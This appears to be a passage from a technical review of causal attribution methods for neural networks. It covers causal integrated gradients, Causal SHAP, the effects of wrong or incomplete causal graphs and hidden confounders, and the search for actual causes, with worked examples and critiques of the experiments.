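Integrated gradients (IG) scores all inputs together, because one backward pass gives the network's gradient for every input. But it treats the inputs as unrelated, so status scores zero in the network that returns only education. In October 2026, Michiels and colleagues posted a preprint describing causal integrated gradients (CIG), which adds a causal graph of the inputs and keeps most of the speed. They developed it for gene expression data, where a network may take thousands of genes as input and some genes control others. To their knowledge, no earlier gradient-based attribution accounted for such dependencies. Nobody appears to have tested CIG independently.

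### Splitting the movement of each input

IG belongs to a family of methods that move the input along a path from a baseline $b$ to its actual value $x$. Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be the point reached at $\alpha$, with $\gamma(0) = b$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. By the gradient theorem, the contributions of the inputs add up to the change in the output $F$, whichever path connects the two points:

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(b).$$

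Every path method therefore satisfies completeness. IG uses the straight-line path. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) interprets an input's IG score as the average effect of slightly increasing that input along the path, multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline.

CIG lets each input depend on its direct causes as well as on $\alpha$. In the income example, education then moves partly because status moves and partly for reasons of its own. The chain rule separates the two:

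$$\frac{d\gamma_E}{d\alpha} = \frac{\partial \gamma_E}{\partial \alpha} + \frac{\partial \gamma_E}{\partial \gamma_S}\,\frac{d\gamma_S}{d\alpha}.$$

CIG credits education with the first part and status with the second. For the general formula, let $g_i$ be the network's gradient with respect to input $i$, $\gamma_i'$ the input's whole movement along the path, and $m_i$ the part of that movement that its causes do not explain. Let $t_{ij}$ be how far input $j$ moves when $i$ moves by one unit. The score of input $i$ is then

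$$R_i = \int_0^1 \Big( g_i\,m_i + \sum_j g_j\,t_{ij}\,\gamma_i' \Big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $j$ runs over the inputs that $i$ directly influences. The first term gives the direct part and the sum gives the indirect part.

In this example, the network returns $e$, $E = 2S + U$, the person has $s = 1$ and $e = 2$, and the baseline is zero for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to the person's values, status is $\alpha$ and education is $2\alpha$. Education is always twice status, so none of its change is independent of status and it receives 0. Status has no direct part, because the network doesn't use it. Its indirect part is the integral of $1 \times 2 \times 1$, which is 2. CIG therefore gives status 2 and education 0, whereas IG gives status 0 and education 2.

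CIG uses the same gradients at the same points as IG and only transfers part of each input's IG score to that input's causes. The transfers cancel in the sum, so the scores still add up to the change in the output. The same calculation for other people and networks gives:

| Network | Status, education | IG scores | CIG scores | Direct and indirect parts for status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 1, 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
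| $e$ | 1, 3 | 0 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| $3e - 4s$ | 1, 2 | −4 and 6 | 2 and 0 | −4 and 6 |
| $3s + e + se$ | 1, 2 | 4 and 3 | 7 and 0 | 4 and 3 |

In the second row, this person has one unit more education than their status implies, and education receives credit for that unit. In the last row, status receives 7, its total effect. Pearl's definitions gave a direct effect of 3, an indirect effect of 2 and an interaction of 2. CIG adds half of the interaction to the direct effect and half to the indirect effect.

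### The surrogate and the residual

To apply the formula, an analyst needs to know how much each input moves when one of its causes moves. Michiels and colleagues assume that every input is a function of its causes plus a residual:

$$x_i = c_i(\text{causes of } x_i) + h_i(\alpha).$$

The residual $h_i$ is the part of an input that its causes do not explain. A separate model, the surrogate, learns to predict each input from its causes. The surrogate's slopes give the transfers, and the change in the residual from one step of the path to the next gives the direct part.

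Any differentiable model can serve as the surrogate. The one in the paper expands each cause into a set of simple functions (powers, powers that start at a learned threshold, and sine waves) and sums the contributions of all causes. It stores coefficients only for arrows in the graph. In the largest experiment, it had 65 functions for each of 11,737 arrows, or about 763,000 coefficients. Storing coefficients for every possible pair of the 6,941 genes would have required about 3 billion. Because the surrogate sums separate contributions, it cannot represent two causes that act only in combination.

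The preprint's abstract describes the path as following the causal graph, but the calculation still uses the straight line, which can cause errors when relationships are curved. Suppose that $E = S^2 + U$, the network returns $e^2$, and a person has $s = 1$ and $e = 1$. Their education is exactly what their status implies, so education should receive 0 and status 1. But halfway along the straight line both inputs are 0.5, while a status of 0.5 implies an education of only 0.25. The residual rises from 0 and then falls back to 0, and the gradient is larger while it falls, so CIG gives education $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ and status $\tfrac{4}{3}$. A path along the curve $e = s^2$ would give the right scores. In a linear network, the straight line doesn't cause this error, because the direct part depends only on the residual's first and last values.

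A second version, causal expected gradients, averages over many baselines instead of using just one. It needs many steps for each baseline, because CIG estimates the residual's movement from differences between neighboring steps. With 10 baselines of 10 steps each, it did worse than CIG with one baseline and 100 steps.

### Longer causal chains

The formula above passes credit up only one arrow. In the earlier chain with $E = 2S$ and $R = 3E$, the network computed $s + e + r$, and raising status from 0 to 1 had a total effect of 9. The one-step formula gives status 3, education 6 and job role 0. Status misses the 6 that runs through both education and job role, as it does in the published steps of Reddy and colleagues. Those steps drop the 6 entirely, whereas CIG must assign it to some feature and assigns it to education.

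An appendix extends the formula to any number of steps. With two steps, status receives the full 9. The published implementation stops at two, which Michiels and colleagues found sufficient in their experiments. In longer chains, two steps can still leave the credit with an intermediate variable. In the earlier chain of ten schooling stages, where the network reads only the last one, the two-step version gives the whole change of 2 to the eighth stage and nothing to status, at the start of the chain. Following all nine arrows would give status the 2, whereas its causal Shapley value was 0.2.

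### Which axioms survive

Completeness holds for any graph and any surrogate because the transfers always cancel, so it is no evidence that the graph is right. With 100 steps, the numerical error on synthetic data was at most 0.2% of the change in the output, and it halves when the number of steps doubles.

Three other properties of IG hold only under certain conditions. If the graph and the surrogate stay the same, two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores (implementation invariance), and the scores of a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores (linearity). Two inputs that can be swapped without changing the network's output receive equal scores only if they also have the same causes, effects and equations (symmetry).

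The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that the network does not use. CIG violates this axiom by design, as do causal Shapley values. For example, CIG gives status a score of 2 even though the network does not use it.

Sensitivity requires that an input get a nonzero score if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the prediction changes. Michiels and colleagues prove this only for the direct part of the score, and it can fail for the whole score. Suppose a network computes $e - 2s$, and a person has status $s = 1$ and education $e = 0$. Only status differs from the baseline, and the output is $-2$. The direct part of status is $-2$ and its indirect part is $+2$, so its score is 0, and education gets $-2$ although it equals its baseline. These scores make causal sense because this person has two units less education than their status implies, but a reader who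 expects CIG to behave like IG could easily misread them.

### The concentration on root causes

Where the formula applies, inputs with no causes in the graph receive most of the credit. This is useful for finding where an influence starts. For example, a biologist who wants to know which gene set off a response gains little from a list of the hundreds of genes that responded. Asymmetric Shapley values also favor ancestors, as *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* notes, and they give the same attributions of 2 and 0 in the running example.

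Education receives an attribution of zero even though a scholarship that raised someone's education from 0 to 2 would raise the prediction by 2. CIG credits education only for the part that status does not explain, so a mediator close to its expected value receives almost no attribution, however strongly it affects the output. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underweight intermediate inputs and suggest that future work spread the indirect effects more evenly.

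The total score can also hide what the network does. The networks $e$ and $3e - 4s$ both receive scores of 2 and 0, although the second subtracts status. An auditor would need the second network's separate parts, $-4$ and $6$, so it is better to publish those than their sum.

### Rank correlation on a synthetic model

The first experiment used random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features and chains of at most two arrows. Of the features that had causes, a third followed a linear equation, a third followed a flattening curve, and a third followed an equation with an interaction. The target was a weighted sum of a random 20% of the features. Michiels and colleagues compared the scores with the conditional effect of setting each feature to its actual value instead of its baseline, while the other root causes kept their values.

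For root causes, CIG's ranking had a nearly perfect correlation with the true ranking. Causal Shapley values did almost as well, and IG and conditional Shapley values did much worse. CIG also did best when the ranking included all features, although its scores for mediators measure something other than their true effects. In the running example, the true effect of education is 2, but CIG gives it a score of 0.

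This experiment used Lasso regression, a linear model, rather than a neural network. If the equations between features are also linear, the CIG score of a root cause within two arrows is exactly its conditional effect. The result therefore confirms that the method works where theory predicts it should. It provides little evidence about nonlinear networks, where integrating along a straight line can distort the scores.

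CIG initially received the true equations. A learned surrogate gave almost the same rankings but less accurate effect sizes. In a separate check, the median error in the indirect effects was about 29%, both for features whose causes interact and for features with linear equations. For features whose causes interact, the error had an average correlation of 0.57 with the product of the two causes, compared with 0.09 for features with linear equations.

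CIG explained 100 examples in minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours. The Shapley calculation used 10 random feature orders and 50 background samples, reduced to 4 orders and 10 samples for 464 or more features. Four orders give noisy scores for hundreds of features, which favors CIG in the accuracy comparison. The reduction also shortens the Shapley calculation, so the speed comparison understates CIG's advantage. CIG is faster because it needs fewer evaluations. On a dense graph, the computation for both methods grows with the square of the number of features, while on a sparse graph CIG's computation grows linearly.

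### Driving genes in simulated cells

The second experiment used Dyngen, a program that simulates gene activity in developing cells. Each of five simulations produced 10,000 cells with 2,548 genes, of which 2,320 to 2,494 remained after filtering. Of these genes, 48 encoded transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A network with three hidden layers learned to predict how much simulated time had passed for each cell. The experiment tested whether an attribution method would rank the "backbone" transcription factors, which drive the simulated development, above the other genes.

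CIG scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, with a standard deviation of 3.2 across the simulations. It scored higher when it followed two arrows instead of one, and when it used the more flexible surrogate. The best competitor was SHAP's partition explainer, which groups correlated genes. Causal Shapley values would have taken too long to compute. Training the surrogate took 21 minutes and explaining up to 3,000 cells took 8 minutes, while causal expected gradients with 100 baselines took over 18 hours.

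However, CIG received the simulation's true gene network, which also determines which genes count as drivers, and none of the other methods did. To test whether CIG relied only on this graph, Michiels and colleagues used six transitions between cell states, each with its own driving factors. CIG ranked the right factors significantly higher in all six, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for deep networks) in two, and IG in none. The graph is the same for every cell, so CIG must also use information about the individual cells. But that information could come from gene activity alone, since a factor that is active in only one transition stands out even without the neural network. Comparing CIG with a ranking based only on gene activity and position in the graph would have been a more demanding test.

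### Cells exposed to interferon

For the third experiment, Michiels and colleagues used data that Kang and coauthors had published in 2018 on blood cells from eight lupus patients. Some cells had received interferon-β, a signal that activates defenses against viruses, and the rest served as controls. The team trained a network with 25 hidden neurons on cells from six of the patients to distinguish treated cells from controls by the activity of 6,941 genes.

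Nobody knows the true causal graph of these genes, so CIG used OmniPath, a curated database, with 399 arrows removed to avoid loops. The remaining arrows connected 3,792 genes. For the other 3,149, CIG gives the same result as IG. Some genes are four arrows below the nearest root, too far for the two-step formula to pass their credit up to it. The whole calculation took 3.8 hours for 5,090 cells.

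The researchers used a second gene network, which the program SCENIC had inferred from the training patients, to find the transcription factors that respond to interferon. CIG ranked these factors higher than DeepSHAP and IG did, with test statistics two to three times as large. Only CIG's top five to ten genes included more of these factors than chance would predict.

This test compares the responsive factors with all other genes, not with other transcription factors. CIG uses OmniPath to identify which genes regulate others, and it assigns those genes more credit. CIG would therefore do well on this test even if it could not distinguish factors that respond to interferon from those that do not.

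A further test favored the competitors. It took the genes whose activity differed significantly between stimulated and control cells and counted their share among each method's highest-ranked genes:

| Cell type | CIG, top 10 | DeepSHAP, top 10 | IG, top 10 | CIG, top 100 | DeepSHAP, top 100 | IG, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cells | 52% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 94% | 90% |
| CD14+ monocytes | 48% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 96% | 93% |
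| CD4 T cells | 34% | 96% | 96% | 61% | 91% | 89% |
| NK cells | 42% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 85% | 80% |

The three other cell types showed the same pattern. Michiels and colleagues explain that CIG favors upstream regulators, whose own activity rarely changes much. This is plausible, but the pattern could also be due to chance. If the network and the surrogate are linear, the difference in a root gene's score between stimulated and control cells is the difference in its activity multiplied by its total weight. A regulator with hundreds of targets can have a very large weight, so a chance difference in its activity could put it near the top of the ranking. CIG's rankings were fairly stable across random seeds, but this does not rule out chance differences in the cells. Switching off individual regulators in the laboratory would help distinguish the two explanations, and the researchers recommend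 experiments before anyone draws biological conclusions.

They also looked for known biological pathways among each method's top 100 genes, leaving out genes the methods shared. CIG's genes matched several immune pathways, including the interferon response, while DeepSHAP's matched only the interferon response. The same few regulators, such as *JUN*, *FOS* and *MYC*, appear in many of CIG's pathways, so its matches are not independent.

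In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) computed attributions for a network that classifies 33 types of tumor and looked for matching gene sets. Attributions from untrained networks and a simple ranking by average gene activity also produced significant and plausible matches. Replacing the ten highest-ranked genes distinguished the methods better, lowering the network's classification margin by 29.3 for IG, 19.9 for an untrained network's attributions and 17.1 for the ranking by activity. Grundy did not test CIG, but her result means that the pathways found with CIG do not by themselves show that its scores reflect what the interferon network learned.

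### Compared with trained links

Like layer 0 in AHCE, CIG's surrogate predicts each input from its causes and needs a graph without latent confounders. But CIG fits these relationships after the network is trained and leaves the network unchanged, so it works on any differentiable model.

CIG keeps each person's residual, which layer 0 leaves out, and can attribute it to education. CIG divides up one prediction, whereas AHCE estimates average effects over a range of interventions. Trained links are more useful to a developer who can still change the network and wants to restrict its direct or indirect effects. CIG suits someone who has a finished network with thousands of inputs.

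CIG relies on relationships that the network does not contain, a practice Reddy and colleagues had warned against. Michiels and colleagues call their method "true to the data rather than to the model" and do not recommend it for finding a model's peculiarities. Yet their synthetic test uses effects on the model's output as the ground truth, and only the relationships between the inputs come from the data.

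CIG scores therefore do not measure effects on the real outcome. In the earlier model where income depends only on innate ability, a perfect predictor computes $e - 2s$. For someone with a status of 1 and an education of 3, CIG assigns a score of 0 to status and 1 to education, although education has no effect on income in that model.

The interferon experiment has the same limitation, because the network predicts a cause from its effects. Changing a gene's activity could change the network's prediction, but not whether the cell had received interferon. The gene graph also leaves out interferon, which is a common cause of changes in many of the genes' activity. If the surrogate was trained on stimulated and control cells together, its estimates of how genes affect one another probably include some of interferon's influence.

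## When the causal graph is wrong or incomplete

Every method that reports indirect effects needs a causal graph. CIG, AHCE and causal Shapley values all take the arrows as given, and nothing in the network shows whether an arrow points the right way. In the running example, education follows $E = 2S + U$, the network returns $e$, and a person has a status of 1 and an education of 2. The scores for status and education depend on which way the analyst draws the arrow:

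| | Status causes education | Education causes status |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of moving status from 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| CIG | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

Both columns use the same data, network and person. Reversing the arrow moves the attribution from status to education, because changing status would then not affect education.

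### Why data may not settle the direction

If $S$ and $U$ are normally distributed with variance 1, education has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 2 with status. A model with the opposite arrow produces exactly the same distribution. In that model, education comes first with a variance of 5, and

$$S = 0.4E + V,$$

where $V$ is independent noise with a variance of 0.2. Raising someone's status by 1 raises their education by 2 in the first model and does nothing to it in the second. Collecting more records cannot distinguish the two.

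With three or more variables, patterns of independence can help distinguish causal graphs. Suppose status ($S$) and job role ($R$) are linked only through education ($E$). The chain $S \to E \to R$, the reversed chain $S \leftarrow E \leftarrow R$ and the fork $S \leftarrow E \to R$ all imply that status and job role are related in the population but independent among people with the same education. These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences, so tests of independence cannot distinguish them. The collider $S \to E \leftarrow R$ instead implies that status and job role are independent in the population but related among people with the same education. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked.

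The full income graph links every pair of inputs, so it implies no independences. Status, education and job role can stand in six causal orders, and all six fit the data equally well. Further assumptions can help identify the right order. For example, if the relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, only the correct direction leaves a residual independent of the cause. The order of events is often a better guide, since most people finish school before they start a job.

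### Where graphs come from

Most studies so far have relied on existing knowledge of the subject for the causal graph. For a dataset on cars, Reddy and colleagues drew the graph themselves and then asked the language model GPT-3.5 about each arrow.

In fields with thousands of variables, a curated database can replace the expert. Michiels and colleagues started from 22,624 regulatory interactions in OmniPath and scored each by its evidence, including the number of references and the agreement among sources about its direction. They dropped unsupported and low-scoring interactions, which left 12,136 arrows. When they removed arrows to break loops, they kept the better-supported ones where they could. Genes regulate one another in loops, so some of the deleted arrows may be real. A score that counts references also favors genes that many laboratories have studied.

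The remaining option is to infer the graph from data. SCENIC, which Michiels and colleagues used to check their results, does this for genes, but it considers only known transcription factors as regulators. Most of its information about direction therefore comes from prior biological knowledge rather than from the measurements. It also uses a random search, so Michiels and colleagues ran it ten times on the same cells with different seeds. Any two runs shared only 58% to 60% of the arrows that either had found. On the full dataset, 74,426 arrows appeared in at least one run and 19,055 in all ten. For their check, they kept arrows that appeared in at least eight runs.

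### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combined causal discovery with Shapley values, so that an analyst needs no graph in advance. They find the graph with the Peter-Clark (PC) algorithm, a standard method based on tests of independence. One of their synthetic datasets shows how it works. Smoking and stress are independent, and both influence coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer:

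$$\text{coffee} = 2\,\text{smoking} + \text{stress} + \text{noise},$$
$$\text{risk} = 2\,\text{smoking} + 1.2\,\text{stress} + \text{noise}.$$

PC starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes the link between smoking and stress because they are independent, and the link between coffee and risk because they are independent once smoking and stress are fixed. It then looks for colliders. Smoking and stress are both linked to coffee but not to each other, and they were independent without holding coffee fixed, so both arrows must point into coffee. The same reasoning applies to risk. If pointing a remaining link one way would create a new collider or a loop, PC points it the other way. Any links still undecided stay undirected, and the result represents a class of Markov equivalent graphs.

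A second algorithm, IDA (Intervention calculus when the DAG is Absent), estimates the strength of each effect by regression and returns one estimate for each possible graph. If status and education were the only variables, PC would leave the link between them undirected, and IDA would return effects of 2 and 0 for status on education. Ng and colleagues use the mean, which is 1 here and wrong in both graphs.

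They multiply the effects along each path from a feature to the outcome and add up the paths. This gives the feature's total effect on the outcome, $W_i$. If $\phi_i$ is its causal Shapley value, its Causal SHAP score is

$$\frac{\gamma_i\,\phi_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j\,\phi_j}\,\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\big), \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}.$$

The weight $\gamma_i$ is the feature's share of all total effects, and the rescaling makes the scores add up to the change in the prediction. To compute the Shapley values, Ng and colleagues draw each hidden feature from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of its causes.

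Suppose income equals education plus noise and PC has found the right graph. In the running example, both causal Shapley values are 1. The total effects on income are 2 for status and 1 for education, so the weights are $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the scores are 1.33 and 0.67. The causal Shapley values already include the influence of status through education, and the weights count it again.

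The weights also depend on units. If the records give education in months instead of years, its effect per unit falls to $\tfrac{1}{12}$ and the scores become 1.92 and 0.08, although the person and the predictions are the same. Standardizing the features first would avoid this.

The rescaling breaks consistency, a property that Ng and colleagues claim for the final scores. Consistency means that a feature's score does not fall from one model to another if its contributions are at least as large in the second. Suppose two independent features have weights of $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and each has a value of 1 and an average of zero. The first feature's score is 1.67 in the model $x_1 + 4x_2$ but 1.33 in the model $x_1 + x_2$. Its contribution is 1 in both models, so its score should not have fallen.

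#### Results

On the two synthetic datasets, Ng and colleagues used ordinary SHAP scores from a smaller model as the reference. This model read only the features that start a causal path to the outcome. These are some of the scores for lung cancer:

| | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Independent SHAP (marginal) | 3.95 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
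| Asymmetric Shapley values | 5.94 | 1.91 | −0.08 |

Causal SHAP came closest to the reference. The published errors of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 1.6357 for independent SHAP are sums of squared errors, although the table lists them as RMSEs. The actual RMSEs are about 0.09 and 0.90, so the ranking is the same. The scores probably describe a single person, because smoking would not be 20 times as important as stress in an average over many people.

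Coffee's score of zero correctly describes its effect on the disease but not its effect on the model's output. The marginal score of 1.82 means that the output changes when only the coffee entry changes. Causal SHAP multiplies this influence by zero because coffee has no path to cancer in the graph, and the rescaling gives coffee's share to the other features. An auditor would not learn from this score that the model relies on coffee.

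In the second dataset, diet and sleep influence body mass, which influences both mental health and cardiovascular risk. The reference scores were 0.55 for diet and 3.64 for sleep. Causal SHAP was again closest overall, with 0.24 and 2.24, while independent SHAP gave −0.55 and 0.11.

PC recovered the correct graph in both cases, but both graphs are unusually easy. Each contains colliders that fix the direction of every arrow, so neither test shows how the method performs when PC leaves links undirected.

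The true causal graph was unknown for the real data. Ng and colleagues revealed the features to a model from the highest-ranked to the lowest and measured how well it separated the classes, using the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome, compared with 0.8589 for the best alternative. For colorectal cancer it scored 0.6271, compared with 0.6263. These differences are too small to be meaningful, since the standard deviations over five runs were around 0.02. A method can also score well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they are causes.

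Finding the graph for the bowel data took little time. PC ran in 0.26 seconds and IDA in 1.56 seconds, while the Shapley calculation took about six minutes. But with 31 features and 294 training cases, many independence tests have little power, and PC deletes a link whenever a test fails to detect a dependence.

### Missing, false and reversed arrows

Reddy and colleagues tested the effect of missing arrows on the synthetic data described earlier, where $W$ influences the outcome only through $Z$ and $X$. They trained linked networks with and without each input's outgoing links and compared the networks' total effects with the true ones. Removing $W$'s links doubled its RMSE from 0.04 to 0.08. The error for $Z$ rose from 0.05 to 0.06, and the error for $X$, which influences no other input, stayed at 0.10. The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.08.

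Without its links, $W$ can have only a direct effect on the output. If the network correctly learned that this direct effect is zero, the error of 0.08 equals the size of the total effect. The correct links would then have removed only half of the error.

Michiels and colleagues also tested false and reversed arrows. In the simulated cells, they damaged the part of the gene network that connects the backbone genes and measured how well CIG still ranked the driving transcription factors. With the correct graph, the score was 97.8:

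| Change to the backbone arrows | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing arrows does the most harm because it shifts credit from the driving genes to their targets, whereas removing arrows only stops credit from reaching the driving genes. Errors in the arrows among the housekeeping genes, which play no part in the simulated development, left the score between 96.4 and 98.0. In the synthetic benchmark with 100 to 1,000 features, removing and reversing arrows also lowered the rank correlation with the true effects, while adding false arrows hardly changed it.

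Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows do little harm because there is no real dependence along them, so the surrogate learns weights near zero. But their test added false arrows to a graph that still contained all the true ones, and a real database can contain false arrows while also missing true ones. Suppose status influences both education and job role, with $E = 2S + U$ and $R = 3S + V$, and the analyst adds a false arrow from education to job role. If the graph also includes the arrow from status to job role, the surrogate can predict $R$ from status and gives education a weight of zero. If that arrow is missing, education acts as a proxy for status and receives a weight of 1.2. CIG would then credit education for a job role it did not influence.

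### Hidden common causes

In the earlier example of an unrecorded neighborhood, a hidden common cause exaggerated the influence of status on education. It can also create an apparent influence where none exists. Suppose status has no influence on education, but the neighborhood, $H$, affects both:

$$S = H + V, \qquad E = 2H + U,$$

where $H$, $V$ and $U$ are independent with variance 1. Status and education are correlated, so an analyst may draw an arrow from one to the other, and a regression of education on status finds a slope of 1.

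Someone with $H = 1$ and no other deviation from the average has status 1 and education 2, as in the running example, and the network again returns $e$. CIG gives status and education scores of 1 each. The correct scores are 0 and 2, because changing this person's status would not change their education.

Michiels and colleagues write that the effect of an unmodeled confounder ends up in the residual, and so in the direct effect of the feature it influences. In this example, only half of the confounder's effect ends up there. The other half goes to status, because the regression attributes to status everything about the neighborhood that status can predict.

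Their closest test used features with two causes each. They removed one cause from the graph and compared the indirect effects with those from the true equations. The median relative error rose from about 29% to 79% for features with linear equations and to 74% for features whose causes interact. The indirect effect was off by more than half for 81% of the linear features and 69% of the others. This measures the error from omitting a cause, but not necessarily from omitting a confounder, because the removed cause may not have influenced the remaining one. Much of the error comes from leaving out the removed cause's own contribution.

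The grouped causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues can allow for hidden common causes. Ng and colleagues assume that none exist, but suggest replacing the PC algorithm with FCI, which can handle hidden variables.

### The cost of using no graph

An analyst who doubts every available graph might prefer to treat the inputs as independent. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* measures what this costs for explanations that list causes instead of scoring features. It uses a definition by Halpern and Pearl, under which a set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

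1. The features have their stated values, and the network makes the prediction.
2. Giving the features other values would change the prediction, possibly while some of the remaining features stay fixed at their actual values. All other features respond according to the SCM.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The features held fixed in the second condition are called a contingency. In one example, a network rates a loan applicant with high expenses and a negative cash flow as high risk. Lowering the expenses alone changes the rating, so high expenses are a cause. Correcting the cash flow alone does not change it, because under this applicant's equations the correction would create an unsecured exposure, which keeps the risk high. The rating does change if the cash flow is corrected while the exposure is held at its actual value, so negative cash flow is also a cause,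 with the exposure as its contingency.

Checking every combination quickly becomes infeasible because each feature can be part of the cause, held fixed, or free to respond. With 28 features, there are $3^{28}$ combinations, or about 23 trillion. The algorithm in the study, CausEx<sub>BaB</sub>, checks many of them together. For a candidate cause, it leaves open which other features to hold fixed and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over all the choices. If every output in that range preserves the prediction, it discards all those choices. If every output changes the prediction, it has confirmed a cause. Otherwise, it takes the undecided feature with the widest range, splits the problem into one case where that feature is fixed and one where it is free, and repeats the calculation for each. It starts with the smallest candidates and skips any set that contains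 a cause it has already found.

The algorithm is guaranteed to find all minimal causes, but only for features with two possible values. In tests with a three-minute limit, it finished every run with up to 28 features, where the median time was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs with 30 features timed out, as did all runs with 34. Exhaustive search finished all runs only up to 20 features.

To measure how ignoring the graph affects the results, the researchers deleted all arrows between the features, reran the search and checked the results against the true equations. On 111 synthetic cases, the search without arrows reported 59% more causes but found only 33% of the true minimal ones. Of the causes it reported, 5.0% did not change the prediction once the other features responded, and another 74.3% changed it but included more features than necessary.

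The share of spurious causes was higher in a case study on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). A network used 20 yes-or-no features to predict which households had received an incorrect eligibility decision. Ten of the features follow from the others by federal regulation, so the researchers could copy the causal graph's arrows from the legal text. Without these arrows, the search can remove a household's only elderly member while leaving "elderly or disabled member" set to yes.

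For the 11 different household profiles that the network flagged, the median number of causes was 23 with the arrows and 50 without. Of the 1,118 causes found without arrows, 167 (14.9%) were spurious, and 166 exactly matched a cause found with the arrows. One profile accounted for 475 of the 1,118, so the percentage depends heavily on a single kind of household. The network performed only slightly better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.622, and the researchers caution that a stronger network could give a different figure. Their graph leaves out deductions and state waivers, so some causes counted as spurious could be genuine under the full rules.
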